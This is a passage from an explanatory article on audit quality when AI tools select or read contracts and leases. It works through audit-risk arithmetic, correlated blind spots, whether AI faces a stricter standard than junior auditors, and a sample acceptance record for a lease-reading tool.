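An error count also ignores how serious the errors are. Suppose 45 of the 50 errors are minor, such as a wrong job title, and five could change a conclusion. The reviewers with the 60% catch rate might correct 30 minor errors and miss all five serious ones. Those with the 20% rate might correct five minor errors and all five serious ones. The second group would leave twice as many errors, but the file would be much safer because the remaining errors would all be minor. Firms should therefore measure catch rates separately for serious errors, although those rates will be based on fewer cases.

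### When the tool misses more than expected

The audit risk model from the start of this account can show how a tool's misses affect a whole audit. Suppose the team puts the risk of a material misstatement in revenue at 0.5. If there is one, testing the contracts that AI selected misses it with probability 0.25, and the team's other procedures miss it with probability 0.4. Then

**Audit risk = 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05**

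or 5%, which the partner regards as acceptable. In February the central team reports that the tool does worse than it thought on this kind of contract, and the first miss rate is really 0.35:

**Audit risk = 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.07**

The partner now has to find extra work that brings 7% back to 5%.

Checking the selected contracts more carefully isn't enough. Suppose the 0.35 arises because the tool selects the misstated contract 70% of the time, and the auditor who tests it recognises the problem 93% of the time. Even an auditor who always recognised the problem would miss it in the 30% of cases where the tool didn't select the contract.

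| Response | Change in the calculation | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Check the selected contracts perfectly | First miss rate falls from 0.35 to 0.30 | 6% |
| Improve the other procedures, for example by confirming terms with more customers | Second miss rate falls from 0.40 to 0.28 | 4.9% |
| Add a separate test, such as matching refunds after the year-end to sales before it | The new test misses 0.70 of what the others missed | 4.9% |
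| Repair the selection, for example by reading every contract of the kind the tool handles badly | First miss rate returns to 0.25 | 5% |
| Reassess the risk of misstatement as 0.35 without new evidence | 0.5 becomes 0.35 | 4.9%, but only on paper |

Even the weak test in the third option, which finds only three in ten of the misstatements that everything else missed, is enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Repairing the selection is probably best when the fault is easy to identify, because it deals with the cause. The last option costs nothing, but it doesn't reduce the risk, since the company's contracts are as risky as before.

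### How far to trust the 5%

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the procedures fail independently, and often they don't. For example, if the client's sales staff agreed to refund rights in side letters and kept the letters from the finance department, the AI tool never receives them. A comparison of this year's sales with last year's won't reveal them, and neither will a customer who confirms only the balance owed.

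Suppose the other procedures miss 40% of misstatements overall, but 70% of those that the AI-selected testing also misses. Audit risk is then

**0.5 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.0875**

or nearly 9%. In the worst case, the other procedures miss everything that the first test misses, and audit risk is 12.5%. Shared blind spots could therefore matter more than the fall in the tool's performance. The best compensating work uses different information, ideally from outside the company, and doesn't pass through the same tool.

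The inputs are also rough. For example, if the risk of misstatement is between 0.4 and 0.6, the first miss rate between 0.2 and 0.35, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, audit risk could be anywhere from 2.4% to 10.5%. Under ISA 200, auditors may use a mathematical model for planning and may express risks as percentages or in words, but risk assessment is a matter of judgement, not precise measurement.

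Earlier models of this kind left out the risk that matters most for AI. The appendix to the PCAOB's *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, a superseded US standard dating from 1983, related the risk an auditor could accept in one test to the assurance available from other sources. The FRC's contract example works backwards in much the same way. But one of the US standard's footnotes, which the PCAOB amended in 2010, assumed that nonsampling risk was "negligible" because of the firm's quality controls. Nonsampling risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion for reasons other than an unrepresentative sample, such as misreading a document. It includes both a tool distorting a clause and a reviewer failing to notice.

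If the team finds nothing, the chance that these accounts are materially misstated is about 9%, not 5%. Out of 100 such audits, 50 have no material misstatement and five have one that every procedure missed. The team finds nothing in all 55, so the chance that it has missed something is 5 in 55. At the higher miss rate, the chance is 7 in 57, or about 12%.

The model is still useful for comparing responses. If the 0.5 is wrong, it is wrong in every row of the table, and the ranking of the first four options doesn't change. A partner can use the arithmetic to conclude that the team needs more outside evidence, but shouldn't record audit risk as 4.9% in the file.

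### Whether AI faces a higher standard than people

Audit firms now have to produce error rates for software that reads leases, though few could say how often a second-year auditor misreads one. Rapps (2026), in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, calls this a double standard but says it may make the whole audit process more transparent.

The complaint has some merit, because unaided human work is clearly imperfect. About a fifth of the audits the FRC inspected in 2025/26 needed more than limited improvements. That isn't a human error rate, because inspectors tend to pick risky audits and they grade the audit work, which can be poor even when the accounts are right. Richins, Trotman and Yang (2024) note that regulators have kept reporting a high proportion of negative findings, although other evidence suggests that audit quality is improving.

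Comparing raw error rates would also be misleading, because people review both kinds of work. Suppose a junior's 1,000 statements contain 60 deficient ones, and a manager catches 70% of them, partly because hesitant wording shows where the junior struggled. That leaves 18. Suppose the AI draft contains only 50 but is equally fluent throughout, which is Farrell's point about confident output, and the manager catches 60%. That leaves 20, so the reviewed work is slightly worse even though the tool made fewer errors than the junior.

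To test the tool fairly, the firm would give the same documents to two groups of auditors, one with the tool and one without, and put both groups' working papers through normal review. Specialists who didn't know which group had used the tool would then count the serious errors that remained. The firm would also learn how many hours each method took.

One good reason to ask for more evidence about a tool before its release is that a single fault can affect every audit. Suppose a firm performs 500 audits a year, and the junior on each has an independent 5% chance of overlooking a certain kind of clause. About 25 audits go wrong each year, usually in ways that a colleague on another team would have avoided. If the firm instead uses one tool with a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes it overlook the clause everywhere, the expected number is still 25, but the actual number is either zero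 or 500. A firm can cope with scattered mistakes much more easily than with the same mistake in every file.

This justifies more testing, not a lower tolerance for audit risk on each client. Showing that a tool matches a person's record is also not a defence if the person's work would have been inadequate too.

Too much distrust can also weaken an audit, even if rejecting the tool feels cautious. In the Dutch experiments on AI-supported advice, auditors who discounted good specialist advice were less sceptical and accepted more aggressive estimates from management, the researchers write for the Illinois CPA Society.

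### A model acceptance record

The example below returns to the lease tool. In testing, it missed 2 break options in 180 standard-form leases and 8 in 20 individually negotiated leases. The standard-form result supports a miss rate of no more than about 3.5% at 95% confidence. The second column shows how a partner might use that approval in the audit of a coffee-shop chain with 150 leases. All names, dates and amounts are invented.

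| | Firm's acceptance of the tool | Partner's conclusion on one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Finding break options in standard-form UK property leases, version 2.4 | 138 standard-form leases at 31 December 2025. The team did not use the tool on the 12 negotiated leases |
| Evidence | Test results above. In a training exercise, reviewers caught 26 of 40 planted errors | The team read the 12 negotiated leases and the 20 largest standard ones in full. The tool had missed nothing in those 20 |
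| Remaining weakness | May miss up to about 3.5% of options in standard leases. Unsafe for negotiated leases | At 3.5%, the tool would miss about four options in the other 118 leases, even if every lease had one. No liability there exceeds £90,000, so the likely error is at most about £360,000, against materiality of £900,000 |
| Compensating work | Teams read all negotiated leases, and all leases above a size limit that the partner sets | Property managers outside the finance team listed planned closures. The list agreed with the lease terms in the accounts |
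| Owner | J. Marsh, head of audit methodology. Approved 1 October 2025 | S. Adeyemi, engagement partner. Concluded 16 February 2026 |
| Expiry | 30 September 2026 | Applies to this report only |
| Triggers for withdrawal or more work | An update that changes results on the standard test; two similar misses reported in a quarter; any use on negotiated leases; a relevant change in accounting rules | Before signing: any missed option, a new lease, or a warning from Marsh. After signing: news that the tool missed options in leases like these |

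The partner's column expresses the tool's weakness as an amount of money, compares that amount with what would matter to a reader of the accounts, and adds evidence from people who didn't prepare the accounts. It doesn't rely only on the firm's approval of the tool. The £360,000 is an estimate and the true figure could be higher, so the partner still has to consider it alongside the other errors the team found.

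The owner in the first column needs the authority to switch off the tool without asking the people whose budgets depend on it. The tool should stop working by default on its expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new decision. If Marsh withdraws it early, the central usage log shows which partners to call, starting with those about to sign audit reports.
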